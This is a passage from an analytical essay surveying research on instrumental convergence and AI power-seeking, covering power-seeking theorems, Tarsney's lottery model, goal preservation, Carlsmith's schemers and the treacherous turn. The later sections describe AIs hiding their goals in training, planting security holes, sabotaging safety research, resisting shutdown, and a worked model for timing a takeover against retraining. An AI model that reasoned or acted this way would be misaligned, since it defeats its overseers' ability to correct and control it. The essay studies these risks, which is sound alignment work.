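Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. He also warns that a choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. He concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

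Gallow's model may understate the case for resource acquisition, because he assumes that how much Sia values one outcome is independent of how much she values any other. An agent that wants paperclips would value two outcomes equally if they contained the same number of paperclips, however it had made them. Resources are useful to such an agent because they help it make more paperclips by almost any route. Assigning each outcome a value independently at random almost never produces a goal like this. Gallow could reply that people who claim to know nothing about Sia's desires can't also assume that her desires have this structure. That seems right, but then the case for resource acquisition depends on an assumption about what kinds of goals AI systems will have.

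### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Arguments about AI catastrophe need the premise that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem does not support this premise. He thinks it more naturally supports a different one, that an AI already pursuing such goals would resist being shut down. He calls moving from the first premise to the second "premise shifting." The formal definition of power doesn't support the first premise either, because even an agent that wants to save the whales would like to be in a better position to achieve its goals.

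Defenders can reply that he describes the result too narrowly. The theorem covers reward functions in general and doesn't assume that the agent is already pursuing anything harmful. A harmless-seeming goal that gave a system a reason to resist its operators would be a serious problem in itself, since people rely on being able to switch off a faulty system. But this reply doesn't show how far the resistance would go. A system could avoid shutdown by hiding one mistake or by starting a war, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two.

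Thorstad's next objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, each for a harmless activity such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. In the small environment, replacing shutdown with 100 such states would raise that option's chance of being best from about 24% to about 97% for an extremely patient agent with random rewards.

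If agents would go to Dreamland, we could make them safe by offering it to them. If they would see that all its states are much the same and no better than shutdown, the number of states in an option is a poor guide to whether they will choose it. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, but he thinks it undermines the original argument, which relied on shutdown being only one state.

The best reply is probably to count only differences that matter to the agent. An agent that wants diamonds would be indifferent between shutdown and counting sheep, because neither produces any diamonds, but it would see great differences among the futures in which it keeps working. This would restore the argument for avoiding shutdown in that case. However, the conclusion would then depend on the agent caring about things like diamonds, and counting states alone would not establish it.

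His last objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert", meaning that they don't affect what an agent wants. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, both corners of the left room at 2 and both corners of the right room at 1. It will choose shutdown. It would go right if we swapped the values of shutdown and a right-hand corner, but it acts on the values it has. The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the permuted sets of values.

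Thorstad doubts this for agents that can learn values reasonably well and have been trained reasonably well. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

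Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that counting all permutations equally ignores that some may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may be hard to find a permutation that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. On this reading, the count measures how much work training has to do but doesn't predict the result. Thorstad (2024) answers in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the count would then show at most that designers should use some judgment, and that a separate argument is needed to show that choosing well is difficult.

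The central disagreement seems to be over how precisely training selects goals. The number of bad permutations matters a great deal if training leaves many possible goals open, but hardly at all if it selects goals precisely. The theorem can't settle this because it contains no model of training, though Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have since extended the approach to trained agents.

### Reward functions and agents that fall short of optimal

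In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a 2024 post, Turner writes that he misdirected thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning (training a system with rewards) produces a system that maximises reward. Reward changes how the system behaves in future, but the system may end up pursuing something other than reward, or nothing in particular.

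He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan by comparing possible outcomes according to an internal utility function. They tell us much less about what a system will do after training on a given reward function. Thorstad's 2024 paper similarly distinguishes the function that training rewards from whatever the trained system learns to optimise. To apply the theorems to a real system, we would therefore need to know which internal goals training tends to produce, and these may look nothing like permutations of the reward function.

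Real systems are rarely optimal either. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli consider various ways of making decisions, including choosing optimally, choosing randomly and learning to choose by interacting with an environment. They find that many of these are "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing a setting, such as the goal, can redirect the choice from one outcome to another. They prove that this property is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies. For example, suppose a program always picks its second-favourite of four outcomes, one of which is shutdown. It is far from optimal, but it would still avoid shutdown in three-quarters of the possible rankings.

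This removes the need for perfect rationality, but the result is again a count over possible settings. An agent's limitations can also change which option gives it more power. In an example from the 2021 paper, going left leads to a choice of two outcomes, and going right leads to a choice of three. But two of the three outcomes on the right each require one exact action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. An agent that knew the whole environment would have more power on the right, but one that had learned by trial and error would almost certainly not have found those two actions, so it would have more power on the left.

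## When convergent subgoals conflict

So far, the agent has mostly chosen between having more options and having fewer. In many real choices, pursuing one convergent subgoal puts another at risk. A bid for resources may get the agent destroyed, and an upgrade to its intelligence may change its goals. To predict what the agent will do, we would need to know roughly how it weighs the subgoals on Bostrom's list against each other, and the list doesn't include that information.

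### Survival and resources

Suppose an agent can keep what it has or make a bid for more, and the bid has a probability $q$ of destroying it. If the agent has no inhibitions, the rule built from Carlsmith's factors reduces to a limit on the risk it will accept. With $R$ as the value of success, $K$ the value of keeping what it has and $D$ the value of being destroyed, it makes the bid when

$$q < \frac{R-K}{R-D}$$

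If $R$ is 100 and $D$ is 0, an agent that values its present position at 99 will accept a risk of destruction of up to 1%, and an agent that values its present position at 10 will accept up to 90%. Both want to survive and gain resources, but the second will take a much greater risk of destruction to gain them.

How much an agent values survival also depends on what happens to its goal after it is destroyed. If it values its present position at 90 and its destruction would leave nothing of value, so that $D$ is 0, it will accept a risk of destruction of up to 10%. If a copy would continue its work almost as well, so that $D$ is 80, it will accept up to 50%.

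### Self-improvement and goal preservation

The second conflict is harder to see because a more intelligent agent is normally better at achieving its goals. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI considering whether to build a more capable successor is in the same position as its own human builders. The orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the difficulty of giving a system the intended goals apply equally when the builder is a machine.

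In his example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The steel AI starts to take apart the hardware its maker runs on, and destroys its maker when the maker tries to disable it.

Giving the successor a copy of the same goal may not help. If the first AI's objective counts only the paperclips it makes, a copied objective will count only the paperclips the successor makes, and the two will compete for the same metal. The first AI could instead have both systems optimise a single shared function, or it could rewrite its own code rather than build a successor. Salib thinks most of the difficulty of alignment remains even then, partly because a system develops subgoals during training that nobody chose and nobody can yet identify by examining the system. In a shorter version posted on the Alignment Forum, Salib adds that an AI whose values had drifted would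 want to preserve its new goals rather than change back.

The economist Joshua Gans had already reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In his model, a paperclip AI may refrain from developing the ability to accumulate power, because the system that accumulated the power could deprive the AI of resources for paperclips. Salib considers two of the model's assumptions strong: that the AI can improve itself only by creating narrower systems that specialise in gaining power, and that it can't solve the alignment problem.

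Salib's own prediction depends on the order in which AIs become able to do three things: improve themselves, recognise the danger of a misaligned successor, and align that successor. An AI that can improve itself will do so if it can't yet recognise the danger, or if it already knows how to align its successor. It will hold back if it recognises the danger but can't remove it. Salib argues that this last case is by far the most likely, because roughly human-level intelligence seems to be enough to recognise the problem but not to solve it. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time once AIs reach that level, "at least if AIs have their way".

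The argument gives an AI a reason to hold back, but doesn't establish that this reason outweighs the benefits of improvement. Suppose a successor with the agent's goals would achieve $k$ times as much of what the agent values as the agent would alone, and a successor with other goals would achieve none of it. Building the successor is then better than never building one if the chance that it shares the agent's goals is above $1/k$. An agent that expects its successor to do twice as well needs a chance of more than 50%. An agent that already expects to get 90% of everything it wants can gain at most another ninth, so it needs more than 90%. But an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and expects a thousandfold increase, would go ahead at anything above 0.1%. It might still prefer to wait until it has solved alignment, but the risk of misalignment would not stop it from building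 a successor eventually.

Restraint also has to be widespread. If one AI holds back and a rival doesn't, the first may lose its resources to the rival's successor and have preserved its goals for nothing. Salib accepts that an arms race could push AIs into improvements that none of them wants, but answers that, according to recent work in algorithmic game theory, AIs can cooperate to avoid such traps more easily than people can. Some improvements, such as moving the same program to faster hardware, hardly raise the conflict. The threat that self-improvement poses to goal preservation therefore varies widely, and two agents facing the same threat may choose differently.

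### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney investigates how many of these choices we could predict without knowing what the agent ultimately wants. He represents the agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points in the tree the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies which branch the agent chooses at each of its choice points. Each strategy results in a lottery, which gives a probability for each outcome.

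From any position $t$ in the tree, the agent can still choose from some set of lotteries, written $\mathcal{L}(t)$. It values the position according to the best lottery in the set:

$$u(t) = \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}(t)} \sum_{o} l(o)\, u(o)$$

When two acts lead to different positions, the agent takes the act that leads to the position with the higher value. In this framework, an instrumental goal is a preference between positions, and it is convergent if randomly generated agents tend to share it.

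The random draw of utilities must treat all outcomes alike, as the swapping rule requires, and give some probability to every region of possible utility functions. It must also give zero probability to an agent that values every outcome equally, because such an agent would in effect have no goals. Gallow assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, but Tarsney doesn't.

He then defines three grades of convergence for a ranking of positions. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent offered two positions is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every random draw that meets the three conditions.

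Informally, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney gives four definitions of "wider" and proves how strongly convergent power is under each.

| Power relation | One position gives more power than another if | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | the other's lotteries all lie strictly inside its own set, so the agent can adjust any of them slightly in every direction | Absolute |
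| Permuted inclusion | it meets the test for inclusion once we relabel the outcomes in the other's lotteries | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | it meets the test for interiority once we relabel the outcomes in the other's lotteries | Strict |

A choice of prizes illustrates inclusion when one position offers two prizes and another offers the same two plus a third. The larger set is never worse, because the agent can ignore the extra prize. If there are no ties, the third prize is the agent's favourite one time in three, and the agent then prefers the larger set. The rest of the time it is indifferent and picks a position at random, so overall it ends up with the larger set two times in three.

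Interiority rules out indifference between positions. Suppose one position gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while another lets the agent raise any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/4 on each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes does better in the second position. The general proof works the same way. If the agent can adjust its best lottery a little in any direction, it can move some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

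The permuted relations compare the sizes of two sets even if they contain different outcomes. Tarsney gives an example in which one option gives more power by this comparison, but the agent is no more likely to choose it. Going up gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels A and B turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down gives more power. But an agent that prefers A to B will go up, and an agent that prefers B to A will go down. These preferences are equally likely, so the agent is as likely to go up as down, because the extra lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

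With permuted interiority, the balance shifts toward the position that allows adjustments, because agents that are almost indifferent between the two regions will choose it. Other agents may still refuse more power of this kind. For example, an agent that cares only about A would prefer a fixed 80% chance of A to fine control over a lottery that mostly yields B.

These results support several items on the usual lists, taken one at a time. Survival gives an agent more power in the sense of inclusion, and typically in the sense of interiority too, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left and a surviving agent could usually get that same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries, because an agent can always act as though it had learned nothing. The case for resources is a bit weaker. Money or computing power gives an agent more power in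 the sense of interiority only if it helps with every possible aim, and Tarsney admits that this assumption involves quite a bit of idealisation.

The results are much less informative about conflicts. In the bid for resources, the cautious act offers lotteries that carry no risk of destruction, and the bold act offers outcomes that the cautious one can't reach, so neither act's set of lotteries contains the other's. Tarsney expects this to be normal, because most actions close off some possibilities that other actions leave open. He proves that every agent in his model will accept some small enough risk to reach a position with more power in the sense of interiority, but he doesn't establish how small. In the example at the start of this section, the acceptable risk ranged from 1% to 90%.

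### Why no complete ranking is possible

Tarsney's fifth proposition shows that if a ranking of power covers every pair of positions, it can't be weakly convergent while its strict comparisons ("more power than") are strictly convergent. A less crude definition than these four would therefore fail to meet both conditions if it ranked every pair. For example, the proposition rules out measuring power by finding the highest probability the agent could give each possible event and averaging these probabilities.

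His proof works for three or more outcomes, and an example with four shows why. The agent has two options. The first lets it remove any one outcome, giving the other three a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

An agent that is content with every outcome but one assigns a utility of 1 to each of the three good outcomes and 0 to the bad one. With option one, it can remove the bad outcome and be sure of a good one. With option two, the best it can do is raise the probability of one good outcome, which leaves a 1/6 chance of the bad one. An agent that is content with only one outcome does better with option two, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome. If it instead uses option one to remove one of the three bad outcomes, its chance is 1/3.

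| Agent | Option one: remove an outcome | Option two: raise an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Content with all outcomes but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Content with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If almost all the agents we might meet are of the first kind, and we have no idea which outcome each one dislikes, a random agent will almost certainly choose option one. If almost all are of the second kind, it will almost certainly choose option two. Both populations treat the four outcomes alike, and both can include a tiny share of every other kind of agent, so both satisfy Tarsney's conditions. Whichever option we rank higher, agents in one of the two populations will almost always choose the other. Ranking the options equally doesn't work either, because a random agent would then have to be equally likely to choose each.

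For any agent with four outcomes, option one is better exactly when the utilities of the two middle outcomes add up to more than those of the best and worst outcomes. If we draw each utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens half the time. The obvious measures of power are also the same for both options. The average over events is 31/48, and the average utility that an agent could obtain, which is close to what Turner and colleagues call POWER, is 0.6.

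Tarsney calls the two kinds of agent "easy to please" and "hard to please". The easy-to-please agent wants protection against a few disasters, while the hard-to-please agent wants the ability to bring about a few rare successes. This difference matters when survival and resources conflict. If an AI would be happy with almost any future in which it keeps running, we might expect it to spend its efforts on defence. If hardly any futures would satisfy it, we might expect it to risk its safety to gain more resources. Both would be seeking power, but we couldn't tell which was seeking more of it using a definition of power that ignores their goals.

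### The exception of near-absolute power

Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery, so its set of available lotteries includes all the others. In the four-outcome example, absolute power is worth 1 to both agents. The hard-to-please agent strictly prefers it to either option. The easy-to-please agent prefers it to option two but is indifferent between it and option one, which guarantees that agent a good outcome.

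No real agent could be certain of bringing about any outcome it chose, but near-absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power, because a slight change in the set of lotteries changes the value of a position only slightly. Suppose an agent could give any outcome it chose a probability of 97%, with 1% left on each of the others. The hard-to-please agent would value this at 0.97, far more than the 0.5 it could get from option two. The easy-to-please agent would value it at 0.99, slightly less than the 1 it could get from option one. Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects or would lose a great deal by seeking it.

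Even here we can't infer how much an agent would risk. Suppose both agents currently have option two and would prefer absolute power, but a failed bid for it brings the worst outcome. The easy-to-please agent will accept a chance of failure of up to 1/6, and the hard-to-please agent will accept up to 1/2.

How much this exception matters depends on what opportunities AI systems will have. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world like ours, because even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life. His model also leaves out inhibitions. If an agent might have a strong enough aversion to seeking power, no goal would be absolutely convergent. He replies that if we know nothing about the agent's preferences, an attraction to seeking power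 is as likely as an aversion, so random agents might still lean towards power on balance.

Gaining power also doesn't always involve taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents become rivals for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves to future work the question of when seeking power also means disempowering others.

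### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

The framework can't represent a choice between self-improvement and goal preservation, because Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their utilities will never change. Gallow's model includes such choices and yields a bias towards desire preservation. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent could give up its goals in exchange for greater intelligence without being instrumentally irrational.

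The "timing" in the title of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* refers to the period during which an agent has a goal, not to when an agent would bid for resources or resist being shut down. Rhys Southan explains in a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, an online forum, that the title comes from an earlier version of the argument. He kept it partly because he worried that a new title might disqualify the paper when he resubmitted it to the journal.

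The argument distinguishes choosing suitable means to an end (means-rationality), which is what the instrumental convergence thesis is about, from choosing one's ends for good reasons (ends-rationality). Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to a goal only while it has that goal. Southan and colleagues therefore argue that abandoning a goal never involves failing to take the necessary means to a goal the agent still has. They don't deny that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AIs will abandon their goals.

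A critic in the LessWrong discussion simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish the wall. The critic says that if she decides not to press the button, that decision is her mistake, because she still wants a blue wall and is refusing a means she knows is necessary. She does nothing wrong by leaving the wall alone on the second day, when she no longer has the goal.

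Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure now that you will lack a necessary means later, but they make an exception when that means is still having the goal. By the time Marian fails to finish the wall, finishing it is no longer her goal. The critic answers that refusing a necessary means is irrational whether or not the person later fails, and Marian refuses one while she still has the goal.

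The critic seems to win this exchange, though perhaps not completely. *An alternative norm of intention consistency* sets out the philosopher John Broome's precise version of the requirement, in which every clause refers to the same moment. Roughly, if someone intends an end at a given time, and believes at that time that the end depends on a means and that the means depends on her intending it then, rationality requires her to intend the means at that time. Marian fits this description on the first day, so she can't rationally keep the goal that day and leave the button alone. But she could also meet the requirement by dropping the goal immediately, because the requirement would then no longer apply to her. On this reading, rationality forbids her to let a goal lapse while she still holds it, but doesn't obviously forbid her to give it up at once.

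Other commenters locate the disagreement in how the agent evaluates its future. Take an agent that makes ten paperclips a day, and suppose that after the first day it can either keep its goal or change it to baking cakes. If $V_t$ is the goal it has on day $t$ and $s_t$ is the state of the world on that day, it could score its plans in either of two ways:

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

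The sum on the left uses the agent's current goal to score every day. Keeping the goal scores 20, and switching to cakes scores 10 because cakes have no value under the current goal, so the agent protects its goal. The sum on the right scores each day using the goal the agent has on that day. If ten cakes are worth as much to the baker as ten paperclips are to the paperclip maker, both plans score 20 and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

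One commenter finds the second kind of agent strange because it would immediately want to give itself a very easy goal. If it could adopt a goal that awarded it 1,000 points a day for doing nothing, switching would score 1,010. The objection resembles a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, raised in the same discussion, about agents that modify themselves to be satisfied. Southan replies that the paper isn't about such agents or any particular utility function, and that it claims only that abandoning a goal isn't necessarily instrumentally irrational.

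For the agents in most of this literature, the replies succeed. An expected utility maximiser applies its present utility function to the whole future, so it will normally count a lost goal as a loss. But skill at choosing means doesn't by itself guarantee that an agent evaluates the future this way. Another commenter objects that something an agent doesn't mind losing isn't really a goal, and gives the example of someone who dishonestly tells the boss that their goal is to finish a report when they have no desire to finish it. Southan prefers a broader definition, under which a goal is anything an agent pursues for its own sake, because a superintelligence might not care about things in the way people do.

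This leaves an empirical question about what kind of agent developers will build. One participant expects AIs to judge the future by their present values, because people roughly do, current AIs seem to do so to some extent, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. Southan finds this plausible, but points out that it relies on evidence about particular systems, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis was meant to cover even a superintelligence unlike anything we know. Salib's prediction depends on the same evidence. An AI that judged each day by the goal it had on that day might still fear a separate successor that could destroy it, but it would have no reason to fear an upgrade that changed its own goals.

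## When an agent would act

An agent that judges the future by its present goals still has to choose when to act on them. Carlsmith compares takeover with the best benign alternative, which shows whether an attempt is worth making today. But the agent can also compare acting today with waiting until next year, when it may be much stronger or may no longer exist.

### Wanting, preparing and acting

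"When an agent acts" can mean when it comes to want something, when it starts to prepare, or when it does something that others can see. These may happen years apart.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book, describes an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and making money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Its final goal hasn't changed, but it now has its first reason to overpower the sponsor. If nobody could stop it, it would act immediately. Otherwise, it might hide the idea until it was strong enough.

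What an agent wants therefore depends on what it has noticed, as well as on its goal. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a possible "realisation overhang", in which an AI could work out that it should attempt a takeover but is never run in a setting that leads it to that conclusion until it is far more capable. It might then attempt a takeover almost as soon as it wanted one, with no period of preparation for anyone to detect.

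Preparation can also start long before an attempt is possible. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "schemer" for an AI that performs well in training as a way to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. This kind of preparation is hard to spot because it looks like good work. A schemer might also engage in what Carlsmith calls "early undermining", such as leaving security holes in its developer's code for a later escape or producing safety research designed to fail.

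Early undermining usually reduces the AI's reward in training, and people may catch it. If they do, they could show others a real case of scheming and study how it arose. Carlsmith thinks schemers might therefore avoid all misbehaviour until they are extremely confident of getting away with it. That confidence may be difficult for a roughly human-level system to reach when its developers are setting traps for it. Such an AI might want power for years while only doing its assigned work.

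An agent may also act in stages rather than at a single time. A footnote to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that an AI might at first seek only somewhat more freedom, more resources or better odds of survival, and try to take over later.

### The case for waiting

The best-known argument that an AI would wait is Bostrom's "treacherous turn". In this scenario, the AI cooperates while it is weak, and does so better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning or provocation and starts to reshape the world according to its own goals.

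In Bostrom's story, smarter driverless cars have fewer accidents and smarter military robots kill fewer civilians, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in a closed environment. Its behaviour improves as its intelligence increases, so they release it. Their observations are accurate, but they all come from the period when cooperation was the AI's best strategy.

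LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn*, a short reference page, distinguishes the point at which an agent can take what it wants by force, and so has less reason to trade for it, from the point at which it can resist being shut down or having its goals changed, and so has less reason to seem friendly. An AI might reach these points at different times. If it had copied itself to computers that its developers couldn't reach, for example, it might be safe from shutdown years before it could take what it wanted by force. It would then have less need to please its developers but would still have to trade with other people.

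An agent should wait if its chance of success will improve and it loses nothing by waiting. For example, if an attempt has a 5% chance of success today and would have a 90% chance in five years, an agent should wait if it is sure to keep its goal and its opportunity and doesn't mind the delay.

Bostrom warns against interpreting the idea too narrowly, because one AI may prepare for a strike that a later one carries out. An AI that expects its programmers to replace it with a system of somewhat different design but similar goals might not care whether they shut it down. It might even malfunction on purpose so that the engineers think they have learned something reassuring and trust its successor more.

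The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to learn to fake them, because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. If he is right, an AI that tried to fake them would probably give itself away while it was still weak, an outcome sometimes called a "sordid stumble". One reason for doubt, given on LessWrong, is that many tasks reward general capability but relatively few reward having exactly the goals that humans have. An AI could therefore become good at deception without acquiring human values. Even so, if it has some chance each year of making a revealing mistake, the longer it waits to act, the more likely it is to be found out first.

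### The case for acting early

*Can the AI afford to wait?* gives several other reasons why waiting might be risky for an AI that understands it is in training and performs well to hide a goal that means nothing to humans. Further training might replace that goal with another. People might not care which of two unintelligible goals the AI had, but the change would be catastrophic for an AI with the original goal. The developers might also apply a new safety technique, or abandon the model because a better one has appeared or the board has fired the chief executive. In all these cases, an AI with the original goal may never get another chance to act.

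Training could change an AI's goal even if the AI performs well, which is a problem for the reply that good performance protects the goal. Good performance would remove the pressure to change the goal, but there would be no pressure to preserve it either. Carlsmith, who credits this point to Katja Grace, gives the example of an AI that performs well so that it can make paperclips later. Training might turn it into one that performs well so that it can make staples later, since both would get the same reward.

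Carlsmith also imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Meanwhile, a machine adjusts his brain to make good stacking more likely and bad stacking less likely. Carlsmith doubts that the man would emerge as the same altruist with better bricklaying skills. He might have come to love bricks and no longer want to give the money away.

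An AI might find a way to manipulate training so that its goal survives. The forum post argues that the important question is whether it could do this before it could attempt a takeover. If not, it has a reason to attempt a takeover early, before training changes its goal. The post suggests that the first AI to attempt a takeover may therefore be less capable than people often imagine, perhaps still well below human level at many tasks, which would give people a better chance of defeating it.

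However, an AI that must act soon doesn't have to attempt a takeover. Commenters suggest it could trade or advocate publicly for its goal. Carlsmith adds that it could openly pursue the goal on a small scale now and accept that training will then change it. That would suit an AI that wants only one paperclip. But an AI that wants as many as possible might compare making a dozen today with making $10^{70}$ after a takeover. If it cared only about the expected number, it would wait as long as its chance of success was above roughly 1 in $10^{69}$.

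An AI may also gain nothing by waiting. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a developer trains a new model each year, and only the model due in two years will be able to escape. Suppose the current model wants to make a certain data structure and protects this goal through its own training. The later model's escape still won't help unless that model wants the data structure too. The current model would have to influence its successor's goals, and the successor would have to do the same for the model after it. If similar training gave all three models similar goals anyway, the current model could help the later one escape without needing to survive itself. A deal between models with different goals might also work, though Carlsmith considers some versions of this speculative.

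### A model of the best moment

*Can the AI afford to wait?* suggests that an AI would weigh the rate of "goal decay" against the rate at which its chance of success improves, which would imply a best waiting time. The post gives no formula. The model below is a new illustration of the trade-off with invented numbers, not a forecast.

Suppose an AI can make one takeover attempt, and an attempt $t$ years from now would succeed with probability $1-e^{-gt}$. The AI has no chance today, but its chance rises towards certainty, and it rises faster if $g$ is larger. There is also a constant hazard rate $h$, the chance per unit of time that the AI loses its opportunity, for example because its developers retrain or replace it. The probability that it still has the opportunity after $t$ years is $e^{-ht}$. If losing the opportunity is exactly as bad as failing, the AI should choose $t$ to maximise

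$$V(t) = e^{-ht}\left(1-e^{-gt}\right)$$

It should keep waiting as long as its chance of success grows by a larger percentage each day than its chance of still having the opportunity shrinks. Setting the derivative of $V$ to zero gives the best moment:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1+\frac{g}{h}\right)$$

At that moment, an attempt succeeds with probability $g/(g+h)$. The table shows the results for three agents with $g = 0.5$ per year.

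| Agent | Hazard rate $h$ per year | Chance of losing the opportunity within a year | Best moment | Chance of success at that moment | Overall chance, seen from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0.05 | 5% | 4.8 years | 91% | 72% |
| Exposed | 0.5 | 39% | 1.4 years | 50% | 25% |
| Short-lived | 2 | 86% | 0.45 years | 20% | 8% |

All three agents want power equally strongly and grow stronger at the same rate. The secure agent behaves as Bostrom predicts, cooperating for almost five years and then probably winning. The short-lived agent acts within six months, though its attempt would fail four times out of five.

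The chance of success at the best moment depends only on the ratio of $g$ to $h$. If both rates were 100 times higher for the secure agent, it would still have a 91% chance of success, but it would act after about two and a half weeks. Predicting that an AI will wait until it is likely to win is therefore not enough to predict when it will act.

Better security would reduce $g$. If $g$ fell to 0.05, the exposed agent's best time to act would be after 1.9 years, when it would have only a 9% chance of success. It might therefore decide not to prepare at all. Carlsmith makes the same point about prisoners, who have less reason to start planning an escape when escaping is harder.

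The best moment to act also depends on how bad failure is. Suppose failing is as much worse than losing the opportunity as succeeding is better than losing it. Each agent in the table then waits about 1.4 years longer, and the chances of success at the best moment rise to 95%, 75% and 60%.

When an agent acts also depends on how its chance of success changes over time. If an AI had no chance of success until a robot factory opened in three years, even the short-lived agent would have to wait until then.

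The model only finds the best moment for an attempt, which may still be worse than making no attempt. Only one of the four agents in the earlier table based on Carlsmith's factors would have made an attempt at a 20% chance of success. But an agent with a high hazard rate also has less to gain from good behaviour. Frequent retraining could therefore make a successful takeover less likely while making an early attempt more likely. Moving from the secure row to the exposed row cuts the overall chance of success from 72% to 25%, but brings the attempt forward by more than three years.

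### What changes the date

An agent may not mind having its goals changed. In Carlsmith's example, training turns an AI that wants paperclips into one that wants blue paperclips and has to spend some of its resources on paint. The original AI would lose a little from this change, but would still much rather see the new version in power than an agent with unrelated goals.

To add this to the model, suppose retraining replaces the exposed agent's goal at the same rate as before, but every new version keeps to the original plan. If the agent values a new version's success 90% as much as its own, and each further change lowers that value by another 10%, its effective hazard rate falls from 0.5 to 0.05. It therefore waits 4.8 years, like the secure agent. An agent indifferent to such changes would have no reason to act sooner because of them.

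A series of small changes could still undermine the plan. According to the forum post, an agent halfway through a large change may see the remaining half as small and no longer have a motive to stop it. Carlsmith also considers AIs that value their own survival whatever goals they end up with, or that want AIs in general to have power. He finds these possibilities speculative because they require quite specific goals, whereas the usual argument for scheming was supposed to work for almost any long-term goal.

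Impatience has much the same effect as a hazard. In the model, if the secure agent also had a discount factor of about 0.64 per year, it would act after 1.4 years, like the exposed agent.

A fixed time horizon can rule out an attempt, as it did for the five-minute coffee delivery. Carlsmith describes an AI that wants gold coins over the next six months but won't be able to escape for at least a year, so it has no reason to prepare. If faster AI progress meant the AI could escape after two months, the same goal might give it a reason to prepare.

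When an attempt is already possible, a short horizon can instead make the agent act earlier. Suppose the secure agent cares only about the next year and values a successful takeover in proportion to how much of that year is left. Its best time to act is then after about 0.46 years, when it has a 21% chance of success. It might decide that this chance is too low and never make an attempt.

Rivals give an agent another reason to hurry. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) argues that an AI can't wait forever, because a newer AI with different goals might destroy it or people might discover its plans. In the model, these dangers add to the hazard rate. Rivals can also make success less valuable. Carlsmith imagines an AI at a second-tier company that expects many AIs to revolt in a few years. It could survive until then by behaving well, but waiting may not be worthwhile,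 because stronger AIs might leave it with little or no power afterwards.

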